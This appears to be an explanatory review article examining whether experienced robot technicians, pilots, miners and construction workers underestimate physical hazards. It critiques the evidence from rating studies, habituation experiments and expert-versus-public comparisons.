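# Do Experienced Operators Underestimate Physical Danger When They Supervise Robots and Autonomous Machines?

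## What does it mean to underestimate a physical risk, and who counts as an expert?

Industrial robots, remote ground robots and driverless cars do much of their work with nobody at the controls, but people still set them up, watch them, clear their faults and stop them when something goes wrong. Many of those people have done the job for years, and safety writers often claim that experience weakens a worker's sense of danger. Researchers in psychology, aviation, construction and robotics have each tested parts of that claim, but they define "expert" and "underestimate" differently.

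A technician looks after a robot cell, a fenced area in which a robot arm moves metal parts from a conveyor into a press. When a part jams, she opens the gate, walks in and frees it. She has done this several thousand times without injury. She works with a newcomer in his second week, who has passed the safety course and entered the cell four times. Her kind of job is common. OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, describes a "corrective maintenance worker" who is present whenever the robots run, adjusts speeds, corrects grips and frees jams. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, OSHA's manual for inspectors, recommends putting the robot in manual mode for work inside the fence that needs the power on. Some of the usual safeguards may be inactive in that mode. A person programming the arm in manual mode moves it with a hand-held control called a teach pendant, at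 250 millimetres a second or less.

A technician who looks at a robot arm less often than a newcomer does has not necessarily stopped seeing the danger, though the trade press freely draws that conclusion. *How experienced workers underestimate risk* (Kello, 2017) notes that a large share of serious accidents happen to experienced workers and suggests that long experience makes work less safe. It gives no accident rates, and the share alone can mislead. If experienced workers make 80% of the entries into a robot cell and suffer 60% of the injuries, newcomers are still hurt more than two and a half times as often per entry. *Why Experienced Workers Still Overlook Hazards During Non-Routine Tasks* (Occupational Health & Safety, August 2026) makes a narrower claim about unfamiliar jobs, and OSHA's manual calls "over familiarity" the most common problem among people who program and repair robots.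 Neither gives figures. The claim that experienced workers underestimate danger may well be true, but it needs better evidence and clearer terms.

### Hazard, risk and risk perception

A hazard is a source of possible physical harm. The IEC, which sets international electrical standards, defines it in nearly the same way and lists crushing and cutting hazards among its examples. In the cell, the moving arm, the gripper and any part it might drop are all hazards. Risk is how likely a hazard is to cause harm, combined with how bad the harm would be, which is consistent with the standard vocabulary in Electropedia's *risk* (2013). The arm is a hazard at any speed, but the risk from it depends on its speed, where the technician stands and how quickly she can stop it.

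Risk perception is a person's own judgement of a risk. Researchers infer it from ratings, choices, or behaviour such as how close someone walks to the arm. These measures can disagree, since a worker can call the arm dangerous on a questionnaire and then duck under it. Hunter (2002), in *Risk Perception and Risk Tolerance in Aircraft Pilots*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, points out that a person has to judge both the situation and their own capacity to handle it. Low cloud is a high risk for a pilot qualified only to fly in clear weather, but a small one for an experienced instrument pilot in a suitable aircraft. By the same reasoning, the technician and the newcomer could rate the arm differently and both be right, if the technician really is less likely to be hit.

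### When a lower rating is an underestimate

Accuracy of risk perception is how closely perceived risks match a measured standard, in either their order or their level. Without a standard, a researcher can show only that the technician rates a hazard lower than the newcomer does. The example below uses invented figures. In it, all three hazards cause injuries of about the same severity, so only likelihood matters, and the true rates apply equally to both people.

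| Hazard in the cell | True injuries per million entries | Technician's estimate | Newcomer's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper closes on a hand | 20 | 15 | 60 |
| Gripper drops a part on someone | 10 | 12 | 40 |
| Arm strikes someone | 5 | 4 | 50 |

The technician gives the lower estimate in every row and is much more accurate. Her estimates are off by fewer than 3 injuries per million on average, compared with about 38 for his. She also ranks the three hazards correctly, while he ranks the arm above the dropped part. She underestimates two of the three hazards, but only slightly.

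If the true rates were ten times higher and both people gave the same answers, the newcomer would be exactly right about the arm and closer than the technician on the other two hazards. The technician would still rank the hazards correctly, but her estimates would be about a tenth of the true rates. A study that recorded only the ratings would have the same data in both cases, so it could not distinguish a well-informed technician from one who badly underestimates her risk.

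People's answers also depend on whether the question is about one entry or years of work. At the original rates, the three hazards together injure 35 people per million entries, so a single entry is very safe. But a worker who enters 2,000 times a year for ten years has about an even chance of at least one injury, if the rates stay constant. Two people may therefore agree about the risk even if one calls an entry safe and the other calls the job dangerous.

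Real standards for judging risk estimates usually come from accident records. Hunter describes a study in which O'Hare (1990) asked general aviation pilots, who fly outside the airlines and the military, what share of accidents had each of several causes. They were fairly accurate about weather, but they attributed 57% of accidents to the pilot, when the actual figure was about 80%. They also underestimated their own likelihood of an accident. These are underestimates in the full sense because O'Hare had a standard to compare the answers with. However, the results are for pilots as a group and don't show whether experience makes the error larger or smaller.

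A single robot cell has no such records. At 35 injuries per million entries, a cell entered 2,000 times a year would have one injury about every fourteen years, on average. Researchers therefore have to pool accidents across many plants or measure something easier to observe, such as how far the arm travels before it stops. They can also use the opinion of safety professionals as the standard, but that standard is weak when the accuracy of experts is itself in doubt.

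### Habituation, overconfidence, tolerance and complacency

The technician may have stopped looking at the arm for any of several reasons, and only some of them involve misjudging the risk.

Risk habituation is a weakening response to a hazard or its warning after repeated exposure without harm. *Habituation to pain* quotes the general definition of habituation by Rankin and colleagues (2009), which excludes responses that weaken because the senses or muscles are tired. So the technician has not habituated to the cell's alarm if she ignores it because the noise has temporarily dulled her hearing, but she probably has if she hears it clearly and no longer turns round. She may still be right not to turn round, because an alarm that sounds fifty times a day for no reason deserves less attention than one that sounds only when the arm is moving towards her.

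Some researchers include underestimation in their definition of risk habituation. Kim and Ahn (2020), in *Using a Virtual Reality-based Experiment Environment to Examine Risk Habituation in Construction*, define it as a tendency to underestimate a risk after repeated exposure, but they measured a change in behaviour. Three graduate students with no experience of road maintenance swept debris in a virtual road site while a street-sweeping vehicle repeatedly approached from behind, sounding an alarm. As the approaches went on, all three let the vehicle come closer before they checked on it. The correlations between the number of exposures and the checking distance were −0.46, −0.67 and −0.82. The students explained afterwards that they had concentrated on finishing the task and had begun to believe that the hazards around them would not hurt them, which was true because the site was virtual.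 The pilot experiment is decent evidence that checking can fade within about twenty minutes, at least in three students, but Kim and Ahn had no rate of harm to compare with the students' judgements, so they could not show that the students underestimated the risk.

Overconfidence is confidence in one's own judgement or skill that exceeds one's measured performance, so it too needs a benchmark (see the reference entry *Overconfidence*). *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) divides it into overestimation, overplacement and overprecision. Suppose the technician thinks she can stop the arm 0.3 seconds after an unexpected movement, but takes 0.6 seconds in a test. This is overestimation, and at 250 millimetres a second the arm travels 150 millimetres instead of the 75 she expects. Overplacement would be believing she is the quickest person in the plant when half her colleagues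 are quicker. Overprecision would be feeling 90% certain that her time lies within a narrow range when it falls outside that range far more than one time in ten.

These forms need not occur together. Moore and Healy report that on easy tasks people tend to underestimate their own performance and still believe, wrongly, that they are better than others. On hard tasks both errors reverse. They attribute this to people having imperfect information about themselves and worse information about everyone else. People's estimates of their own performance therefore stay close to what they expected beforehand, and their estimates of others stay even closer. So if clearing a jam has become easy for the technician, she may think herself safer than her colleagues without overestimating her own skill. A survey in which workers compare themselves with the average worker would not show whether they overestimate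 their own skill.

Risk tolerance is willingness to accept a risk one recognises. A technician who knows that she could lose a finger by taking a shortcut, and takes it because the production line is standing still, has not underestimated the risk. Hunter tried to measure tolerance separately from perception in pilots who visited a government website, about 400 of whom completed every exercise. The two were only mildly related. Risk perception had a small but significant correlation with the hazardous events that pilots reported from their own flying, while tolerance had no significant correlation with them. Since the pilots were volunteers and reported their own events, this evidence is suggestive at best, but it counts against the assumption that people who get into dangerous situations are simply the ones who like risk.

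An observer often cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a supervisor perceives less risk or tolerates more. Suppose the arm swings wider than usual while the technician and the newcomer watch from outside the fence, and both put the chance of an injury at one in 5,000. The newcomer presses the stop button, and the technician lets the arm run. They perceive the same risk but have different intervention thresholds, meaning the perceived probability of harm at which a supervisor steps in. Someone who saw only their reactions could easily conclude that the technician had failed to notice the danger.

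Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its failure rate and the harm from a failure warrant. For example, a robot cell's gate may have an interlock, a switch that halts the arm when the gate opens, and a technician may walk in without looking to see that the arm has halted. If she opens the gate 2,000 times a year and the interlock fails once in 5,000 openings, she will walk in on a live arm about every two and a half years, a risk she could avoid with a one-second look. If it fails once in ten million openings, the case for calling her complacent is much weaker. Studies of how people monitor reliable automation have to account for the failure rate, because a person who checks less than a beginner may be checking too little or may have learned how reliable the machine is.

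### Four kinds of expert, and the difference between a novice and the public

The technician is an experienced operator, someone with long practice at running or supervising the machine. Studies also use "expert" for safety professionals, who inspect workplaces and investigate accidents but may never have worked with this robot; robot engineers, who design the arm or build it into a production line; and risk analysts, who work with frequencies and probabilities. These groups know different things. The technician knows which parts tend to stick, while an engineer can calculate how far a fully loaded arm travels after a stop command. A safety professional may have investigated the same injury in six other factories. OSHA gives separate advice to manufacturers, to the integrators who assemble a robot system and assess its risks, and to operators and maintenance workers.

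The distinction matters because findings about one kind of expert are often used in arguments about another. *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine existing studies that compared experts with lay people and found little evidence that experts judged risks differently or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and in the later ones the groups also differed in social and demographic characteristics that are related to judgements of risk. *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) found only one earlier study that had checked the judged size of risks against the true figures. In that study, a mixed group of 15 experts came closer than lay people to the actual annual numbers of deaths. The 2002 paper also compared insurance underwriters with university students. We can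 learn little from these studies about a technician in a robot cell, whose expertise is of a different kind.

Wright, Bolger and Rowe conclude in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* that experts often judge probabilities badly when they lack background data or feedback on outcomes. The technician gets feedback about jams several times a day but almost never about injuries. She is therefore probably very good at predicting a jam, but may be no better than anyone else at estimating the chance of a crushed hand.

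A novice is someone in training for the task or new to it, such as the newcomer in his second week, while a visitor on a factory tour is a member of the public. In *Risk Perception in Aviation Students*, 63 aviation students and 71 students of other subjects rated flying scenarios on Hunter's scale. The students of other subjects saw more risk in three groups of scenarios, but the aviation students saw more risk in those involving weather. We can't tell from the ratings alone which group was more accurate. A little training may raise some perceived risks and lower others, although people who choose to study aviation may also differ from the start. Either way, comparing operators with the public is a poor substitute for comparing them with novices.

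### What a supervisor can see, feel and stop

A supervisor watches an autonomous machine and may stop it, correct it or take over from it. The technician becomes a supervisor when she leaves the cell, shuts the gate and lets the robot run by itself. From beside the fence, she can see the whole arm, hear a motor strain and reach an emergency stop. When she goes back inside to work in manual mode, the arm could hit her, but she can stop it from the teach pendant if the pendant has an enabling device, a switch that lets the robot move only while she holds it.

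A safety driver on board a driverless car sees the road from the driver's seat, feels every swerve and hard stop, can brake or steer, and is in the car if it crashes. The supervisor of a remote ground robot sees only what the cameras cover, after a delay added by the radio link, and feels no motion unless the designers have added motion feedback. The command to stop crosses the same link, so with a half-second delay, a robot moving at two metres a second covers another metre before the command reaches it.

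Some supervisors watch several machines at once, and OSHA notes that mobile robots in factories can work in fleets. A supervisor who divides their attention evenly among ten robots watches each one for six seconds a minute. During the other fifty-four seconds, a robot's stop button is of little use unless an alarm directs the supervisor to that robot.

The supervisor's position also determines whose risk a study should ask about. A technician in the cell accepts a risk to herself. A remote supervisor who lets a robot continue past a pedestrian accepts a risk on the pedestrian's behalf, and could truthfully rate their own danger as zero. Experience in one position may also not transfer well to another. A technician who has learned to recognise a failing gearbox by its sound cannot do so through a camera feed without a microphone.

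## Do experienced operators judge hazards lower than novices do, and are they wrong?

To compare experienced robot technicians fairly with newcomers, a researcher needs operators and trainees who do the same job, and a record of what goes wrong in it. The closest evidence comes from helicopter pilots. Experienced pilots rated some hazards lower than trainees did, and the experienced pilots' ratings matched the incident record somewhat better. In a mining study, novices gave the lower ratings. None of the studies of operators showed that experienced people underestimated a risk, mainly because none could measure its true level.

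### Helicopter pilots and their trainees

*Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) compared 36 experienced helicopter pilots with 28 candidates in training. The pilots had flown an average of 2,412 hours over nearly ten years, and the candidates 55 hours. All were Turkish men who had attended the same military academy and army aviation school, so sex, nationality and schooling could not explain a difference between the groups. Age could still explain one, because the candidates were 22 to 24 years old and the pilots 27 to 41.

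Each man rated the riskiness of 13 incidents from 0 (no risk) to 100 (maximum risk). The table shows the average ratings and each incident's share of all recorded incidents. Minor incidents outside the study made up the other 32%. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large, in that direction, if the groups did not really differ.

| Incident | Share of record | Pilots | Candidates | p |
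|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wire, water or ground strike in very low flight | 11.1% | 81.0 | 82.0 | 0.432 |
| Power drop | 11.1% | 58.5 | 59.7 | 0.418 |
| Loss of tail rotor thrust | 9.9% | 60.7 | 63.5 | 0.323 |
| Hydraulic system failure | 7.4% | 49.4 | 60.2 | 0.014 |
| Excessive use in hover or taxi | 7.4% | 49.7 | 57.3 | 0.102 |
| Transmission failure | 6.2% | 71.4 | 69.1 | 0.332 |
| Spatial disorientation | 4.9% | 72.1 | 69.8 | 0.369 |
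| Tail rotor shaft breakage | 3.7% | 81.3 | 74.8 | 0.178 |
| Power loss | 3.7% | 77.6 | 72.4 | 0.198 |
| Main rotor blade failure | 2.5% | 60.4 | 76.9 | 0.012 |
| Electrical failure | 0% | 29.6 | 49.8 | <0.001 |
| Lightning strike | 0% | 48.5 | 68.9 | 0.007 |
| Birdstrike | 0% | 30.3 | 46.3 | 0.006 |

The pilots rated five incidents significantly lower than the candidates did: hydraulic failure, main rotor blade failure, electrical failure, lightning strikes and birdstrikes. Thomson and colleagues describe the pilots' ratings on the other eight as "still mostly reduced", but in their figures the pilots rated four higher and four lower. Experience had evidently not made the pilots relaxed about flying in general. They rated a broken tail rotor shaft and a loss of power slightly higher than the candidates did, although those differences could easily be chance.

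The five significant results are weaker than they look. The p-values are consistent with one-tailed tests, which count only differences in one direction, and Thomson and colleagues did not correct for making 13 comparisons. All five p-values stay below 0.05 when doubled to count differences in both directions. A strict correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by 13, leaves only the result for electrical failure significant. Still, if the groups did not differ, 13 such tests would produce fewer than one significant result on average, so at least one of the five differences is probably real.

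### Did the pilots judge the risks more accurately?

Thomson and colleagues correlated each man's 13 ratings with the recorded frequencies, then averaged the correlations within each group. The average was 0.29 for the pilots and −0.04 for the candidates, so the candidates' ratings had essentially no relation to how often the incidents happened. Three of the five incidents that the pilots rated lower had a recorded frequency of zero. A fourth, main rotor blade failure, was the rarest of those that had occurred. The pilots' lower ratings for these four seem to reflect knowledge more than complacency.

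However, the three incidents that never occurred account for about half of the pilots' advantage. Correlating the published group averages with the frequencies is cruder than averaging each man's own correlation, but anyone can repeat it from the table. It gives about 0.47 for the pilots and 0.26 for the candidates. Without those three incidents, the correlations fall to about −0.23 and −0.33, so both groups tend to rate the rarer incidents higher than the common ones. The pilots seem to know better than the candidates which hazards hardly ever cause an incident in their service. That knowledge is useful, but it is much narrower than a better overall sense of risk.

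The record is also small. Every percentage in it is close to a multiple of 1/81, which suggests that it contains 81 incidents, with nine wire, water or ground strikes and no lightning strikes. A type of incident whose true share was 3.6% would be missing from a record of that size about one time in twenty. So lightning strikes could actually be about as common as broken tail rotor shafts.

The question asked about riskiness, which depends on severity as well as frequency. At a given frequency, the pilots rated an incident as riskier if they thought it more likely to injure or kill someone, with an average partial correlation of 0.43. Thomson and colleagues do not report the same figure for the candidates. A candidate who rates main rotor blade failure at 90 because he expects it to kill everyone on board isn't obviously mistaken, but comparing his rating with frequency alone would make him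 look less accurate.

Thomson and colleagues suggest that training may inflate the candidates' ratings. Instructors discuss very rare causes of accidents about as much as common ones, which could make the rare ones seem more frequent. Experienced pilots learn about actual incidents. A committee investigates each one and sends every unit a report that divides the blame between pilot, equipment and maintenance, which the pilots then discuss. This is unusually good feedback for such a dangerous job, and if Bolger and Wright are right about how experts learn, it should improve the pilots' judgement. A technician whose employer does not circulate reports from other plants has much less feedback to learn from.

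The study could not have shown that the pilots underestimated any hazard, because a rating of 30 out of 100 for a birdstrike does not correspond to any number of birdstrikes per thousand flights. Only the order of the ratings can be compared with how common the incidents were. The ranking of hydraulic failure looks most like a mistake. It was the joint fourth most common of the 13 incidents, but the pilots' average rating placed it tenth and the candidates placed it ninth. If this is a mistake, both groups made it, though they may have rated it lower because a hydraulic failure is less severe.

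### Why did the experienced pilots choose riskier options?

Thomson and colleagues also gave both groups five imaginary flights, each with a cautious option and a risky one:

- A generator fails on the way back to base, and a radio call asks the crew to go far out of their way to evacuate casualties.
- After an earthquake, at dusk, four more injured people would take the helicopter over its maximum load.
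- Young people at a holiday resort wave at the helicopter, and the pilot could fly very low to salute them.
- The weather is below limits, and the pilot will wait a week for the next flight home if he misses his plane.
- The weather and the plane are the same, but the pilot is leading three helicopters.

Each man's score was the percentage of risky options he chose. Across all 64 men, those with more flight hours tended to score higher. The correlation was 0.424, so flight hours accounted for about 18% of the variation in scores.

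This correlation is substantial, but it doesn't show that men become steadily more willing to take risks as they gain hours. The candidates averaged 55 hours and the pilots 2,412, with very few men in between. If two such groups answer differently, pooling them produces a correlation even if hours make no difference among the experienced pilots. Thomson and colleagues do not report the correlation within either group.

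Every pilot was also older than every candidate. Thomson and colleagues think age is unlikely to explain the result, citing a study of 3,306 pilots in which the circumstances of crashes and the prevalence of pilot error did not change significantly between pilots' forties and early sixties. That evidence is barely relevant to men aged 22 to 41. The candidates were also still in flying school, so they may have given the answer their instructors would want to hear.

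Thomson and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may be responsible, because experienced pilots perform better and know it. This is a conjecture, since they measured neither the pilots' confidence nor their skill and could not tell whether confidence exceeded skill. The scenarios also mix risk perception with risk tolerance. In the first, the risky answer includes the statement that the generator failure is "not too risky for flight safety". The pilots rated electrical failures at 30 and the candidates at 50, and the record contained no electrical failures. A pilot could accept the mission because he correctly judges the danger to be small.

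Flying in weather below limits to catch a plane is much harder to defend. The published index combines the scenarios, so it doesn't show whether the experienced pilots took chances mostly to rescue people or also to get home. The group whose ratings fitted the record better also chose the risky option more often. Accurate ratings therefore don't guarantee cautious decisions, which is a reason to treat perception and behaviour separately.

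### Comparisons between experts and the public

The idea that experts see less risk than other people comes mostly from a different kind of study, in which specialists such as toxicologists or nuclear scientists fill in the same questionnaire as members of the public. Rowe and Wright reviewed nine of these studies in 2001 and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or better. They objected that the groups differed in much more than expertise. None of the studies had matched experts and the public on age, sex, education or similar characteristics, all of which are associated with differences in judged risk.

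Thomson and colleagues give an example from a later study of the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. Of the experts, 93% were men, compared with 63% of the public, and 88% were highly educated, compared with 41%. The experts were also ten years younger on average. If they worried less about the bug, the reason might be their knowledge of computers or any of these other differences. Thomson and colleagues admit that matching experts and the public on these traits isn't always practical, because computer experts were mostly young, educated men.

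Rowe and Wright's second objection, that most of the studies never checked anyone's answers against the facts, matters more for deciding who is wrong. People may also be called experts because of their post, whether or not anybody has tested their judgement. The one earlier study that did check the answers used a question that could mislead. According to Wright and colleagues, Slovic and colleagues (1985) asked people to rate the risk of dying from 30 hazards, giving the least risky a value of 10 and rating the others relative to it. Somebody who gave nuclear power a high number may have been expressing dread rather than estimating deaths.

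Two later studies tried to improve on the earlier work. *Risk Perception in the U.K. Oil and Gas Production Industry* (Wright, Pearman and Yardley, 2000) compared loss-prevention managers, who specialise in preventing accidents, with other managers and students. All the groups judged seven short descriptions of hazardous events in the industry, and their perceptions were more alike than different. Thomson and colleagues suggest this may be because the hazards were less extreme than those in earlier studies. Loss-prevention managers are closer to safety professionals than to operators. The study also does not appear to have tested accuracy, since the 2002 paper by Wright, Bolger and Rowe names only the 1985 study as having done so.

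In that 2002 paper, Wright and colleagues tested accuracy by asking insurance underwriters and students to estimate how often life-threatening conditions cause death, rather than to report a feeling about risk. The underwriters were only slightly more accurate on several measures. Both groups overestimated the chance of dying from a condition and the chance that it would kill someone who had it. They were fairly good at ranking the conditions, but they underestimated how much more likely one was than another.

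These results are some evidence against the view that expertise makes people discount danger, because where researchers knew the true risk levels, the experts generally overestimated them. But underwriters judge other people's risks from a desk, and years of that work could affect someone very differently from years of reaching into a robot cell. The study is better evidence about method, because it shows that a group can rank risks well and still badly misjudge their size. The pilots' correlation of 0.29 therefore wouldn't show whether they judged the size of risks accurately, even if it were much higher.

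A recent comparison of experts and the public has the same weaknesses as the older ones. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public to rate possible developments in AI. Each person rated 15 of 71 developments, which ranged from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". The experts rated the personal risk lower, at 19.3 compared with 34.7 on a scale from −100 to +100. They were also younger (median age 36.5, against 51) and more often men (78%, against 48%). This isn't a test of operators, since nobody had to run or supervise a machine. The non-experts were the general public rather than trainees, and most of the imagined events were not physical hazards. The developments also lie in the future, so there is no record to show which group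 is more accurate.

### Miners and construction workers

The mining evidence suggests the opposite of the pilots' ratings. In *The Effect of Work Experience on Risk Assessment Skills*, Bellanca, Eiter and colleagues (2018) tested 51 volunteers at NIOSH, the US government's workplace safety research institute. The volunteers were 13 safety professionals, 11 experienced miners, 13 miners with less than two years' experience and 14 students on mining-related courses. They looked at panoramic photographs of a surface limestone mine on a large curved screen. The researchers pointed out each hazard and asked the volunteers to quickly rate, from 1 to 5, how severe an accident would be, how likely it was, and the overall risk.

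The published analysis covers two of the hazards: a missing middle rail on a crusher platform, and pipes and cables lying in front of a workshop entrance. The students' odds of giving a low overall rating were about 3.6 times those of the safety professionals. The inexperienced miners rated severity lower than the safety professionals did, and the experienced miners thought an accident at the missing rail more likely than the students did. In a follow-up with 1,232 mineworkers in refresher training, newcomers gave lower overall ratings, but so did people with 21 to 30 years in mining.

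The groups are small, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the students' odds runs from 1.2 to 10.9, so the true difference could be slight or very large. Bellanca, Eiter and colleagues, in *Risk Perception with and Without Workers Present in Hazard Recognition Images*, report a nearly identical figure of 3.6 for slip, trip and fall hazards, but it can't count as a second study because it comes from the same volunteers and one of the hazards is the same.

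Bellanca and colleagues used the safety professionals as their standard because, they acknowledge, no objective one exists. The students' ratings were lower than the professionals', but without an objective standard we can't tell whether they were too low. The professionals' own ratings were also rather inconsistent. Anyone who rates risk by combining likelihood and severity should give higher overall ratings when either one rises, but the professionals' overall ratings did not correlate significantly with either. With only 13 people, this could be chance. Bellanca and colleagues think it may reflect different practices at different sites. Either way, the professionals' ratings are a weak basis for calling someone else's wrong.

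The same project has firmer evidence about noticing hazards. In *Identify the Influence of Risk Attitude, Work Experience, and Safety Training*, Eiter and Bellanca (2020) analysed how many of 101 known hazards in the photographs 49 volunteers found on their own. The safety professionals found significantly more than the students, and no other two groups differed significantly. Miners averaging nearly 14 years in the industry did not clearly outperform students with less than one, though with groups of 11 and 14 people, the comparison could easily miss a moderate advantage. Eiter and Bellanca also describe an earlier construction study by Perlman and colleagues, in which safety directors found more hazards than site superintendents with about as many years of work experience.

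Years of doing a job may improve a person's ability to notice hazards less than years of looking for them. A rating study won't reveal this problem if the researcher points out the hazards first, because an experienced technician could correctly rate the danger of a frayed cable when shown it and still fail to notice it at work.

In the Spanish construction industry, people with longer experience gave lower danger ratings. *Safety Disconnect* (Lafuente, Abad and Vaillant, 2018) surveyed 558 construction workers and 215 safety experts in late 2010 and early 2011. Each person rated the danger of their own tasks from 1 (not at all dangerous) to 5 (extremely dangerous). The workers averaged 3.40 and the safety experts 3.61. A larger share of workers than experts chose 1 or 2 (18% versus 7%), but a larger share also chose 5 (17% versus 11%).

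The gap between the two groups is almost no evidence about the effect of experience, because both had worked for about the same time, 11 years for the workers and 10 for the safety experts. The statistical model that Lafuente and colleagues fitted to all 773 people provides better evidence, and it also accounted for training, workload, interruptions and relations with colleagues. In that model, people with longer experience rated their tasks as less dangerous (a coefficient of −0.21, with a standard error of 0.08). When the model allowed the effect to differ between the groups, the estimate was again about −0.21 for the workers and only −0.08 for the safety experts, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

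Lafuente and colleagues suspect that repeating a task without trouble produces a "naïve" feeling of safety. This could be true, but they had no accident rates for anyone's tasks and no measure of confidence, so a less worrying explanation fits equally well. A builder with twenty years' experience may have moved to safer work, or may do the same work more safely, and either would make his lower rating correct. Their result for training is hard to explain. More hours of training went with higher danger ratings among the safety experts and, if anything, lower ratings among the workers. Lafuente and colleagues attribute the safety experts' higher ratings to excessive certainty in their own judgement, but again they had no measure of certainty, and they did not know the actual level of danger to compare the ratings with.

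Bellanca and colleagues do cite one hint of real underestimation. According to Zimolong and Elke (2006), construction workers rated ladders and scaffolding as less dangerous for themselves than for a co-worker. These ratings can't all be right, since every worker is also someone else's co-worker. But the workers may be overestimating the danger to co-workers rather than underestimating the danger to themselves. Similarly, Moore and Healy showed that people who wrongly think they are better than others do not necessarily overrate their own skill. The finding also doesn't distinguish experienced construction workers from new ones.

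### Why do the studies disagree about direction?

Skill may be part of the answer. Bellanca and colleagues point out that the hazards they analysed depend little on how good a person is at a particular task. A missing rail is about as dangerous to a veteran as to a student, but an emergency in the air may be less dangerous to a veteran pilot than to a student pilot.

The pilots' ratings give this explanation some support. Thomson and colleagues asked both groups to score each incident on 15 characteristics, such as how controllable it was and how much stress affected the outcome. The more controllable the pilots thought lightning strikes and birdstrikes were, the lower they rated the risk. The candidates' ratings of the same two incidents depended on crew coordination and stress instead. The analysis found these patterns by picking the best predictors out of 15 in groups of 36 and 28 people,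 a method that often picks up coincidences. If the explanation is right, experienced operators' low ratings should cause most concern for hazards that skill does nothing to reduce, such as a robot arm that starts without warning.

All of these studies also compared different people at one point in time. Workers who are injured or badly frightened may leave, so that those who remain include more people who have been lucky or who worry less. Veterans could therefore give lower ratings even if no individual's judgement had changed. Following the same trainees for ten years would show whether their judgement changes, but it would be expensive.

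Serious injuries are too rare to count in one workplace, but an easier test could use dropped parts, false starts or emergency stops, which happen more often. The technician and the newcomer could each estimate how many parts the gripper will drop in the next ten thousand cycles, and a counter on the machine would show who was closer and whether each had guessed too high or too low. This would not show whether either of them underestimates the chance of a crushed hand, but it would be a more direct test than any of the comparisons below.

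| Study | Groups | Standard of truth | Direction of difference | Underestimate shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson and colleagues | 36 pilots, 28 candidates | Recorded frequencies, usable for order only | Pilots lower on 5 of 13 incidents | No |
| Wright and colleagues, oil and gas | Loss-prevention managers, other managers, students | None | Groups more alike than different | No |
| Wright and colleagues, accuracy test | Underwriters, students | True frequencies of death | Small differences in accuracy | No, both groups overestimated |
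| Bellanca and colleagues | 13 safety professionals, 11 experienced and 13 inexperienced miners, 14 students | Safety professionals' ratings | Students lower than safety professionals | No |
| Eiter and Bellanca | 49 volunteers from the same four groups | 101 known hazards, for noticing only | Students found fewer than safety professionals | Not tested |
| Lafuente and colleagues | 558 construction workers, 215 safety experts | None | Lower ratings with longer experience | No |
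| Brauner and colleagues | 119 AI academics, 1,100 members of the public | None | Academics lower | No |

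## How can years without an accident lower the sense of danger?

Experiments that repeatedly expose the same person to a hazard can show that person's reactions changing, at least over a few minutes, which comparisons between veterans and trainees cannot. If the technician reacts less to the robot arm after several thousand safe entries than she did on her first day, she may have stopped noticing its alarm, lost her fear of the arm, concluded from her own record that it is safe, or come to trust her own skill. Any of these would make her look calmer, but they lead to different predictions.

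| Mechanism | What declines | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory habituation | Attention to a repeated sound or movement | An unfamiliar alarm brings her reaction back, even though the danger is the same |
| Fading fear | Anxiety near the hazard | She gives the same estimate of the risk as before, but takes more of it |
| Learning from a sample without accidents | Her estimate of the chance of harm | She lowers her estimate for anyone who does the task, and injury figures from other plants raise it again |
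| Confidence that grows with skill | Her estimate of the chance of harm to herself | She rates the same entry as safer for herself than for the newcomer |

Several of these can affect one person at once. Learning from years without an accident and growing confidence both directly lower a person's estimate of the danger, and can make it too low. A technician who no longer notices an alarm, however, might still state the risk correctly if asked.

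### Tuning out the alarm

Road crews hear the warning alarms of construction vehicles all day, which makes them good subjects for a study of sensory habituation. *Immersive Tech on the Alert*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, describes brain recordings that Namgyun Kim and his collaborators made of construction workers and of people with no construction experience. The recordings suggested that the workers still heard the alarms but paid less attention to them. This fits sensory habituation, but the article gives no sample size or effect size, and the two groups may have differed in age or hearing. Playing both groups an unfamiliar alarm would be a better test. If the workers reacted to it as strongly as the other group, long exposure to the familiar alarm would be the likely reason for their weaker response to that alarm.

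Kim's group also tested road workers in virtual reality, using a sweeping task like the one in Kim and Ahn's pilot. *Road Construction Workers' Boredom Susceptibility, Habituation to Warning Alarms, and Accident Proneness* (Kim, Yan and colleagues, 2022) analysed data from 33 workers from an American construction company. An eye tracker recorded whether they looked at an approaching street-sweeping vehicle, which backed away when it was 7.5 metres off. Before the task, each worker filled in a questionnaire that included a ten-point scale of boredom susceptibility, meaning how poorly a person tolerates routine.

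Workers who were more easily bored looked at the vehicle less often (correlation about −0.5). Each extra point on the boredom scale was associated with a checking rate about 11 percentage points lower. The distance at which these workers first looked round also shrank faster over the session (p = 0.041).

The estimated effect of each year of experience on how often a worker checked was almost exactly zero, but the margin of error was about 4 percentage points in either direction, or about 40 points over a decade. Only five of the 35 workers who began the experiment had ten years' experience or more. The study is therefore very weak evidence about highly experienced workers, though it is decent evidence that people differ in how quickly they stop checking.

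The vehicle ran over 21 of the 33 workers, and each extra point of boredom susceptibility nearly doubled the odds of being run over (odds ratio 1.92, 95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.79). But after the first ten approaches, the software triggered the accident when a worker had failed to look on three of the last five, so this result about accident proneness largely repeats the finding about checking. *Construction Workers' Sensation-Seeking and Inattentiveness to Warning Alarms from Construction Vehicles* (Kim, Grégoire and colleagues, 2022) reports the same odds ratio with 20 accidents instead of 21. It is an earlier account of what appears to be the same experiment, so it doesn't count as a replication.

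The accident also ended the session, so the least attentive workers contributed no data from the later minutes. This may have hidden part of the decline in checking, and could be why the effect of time alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.075).

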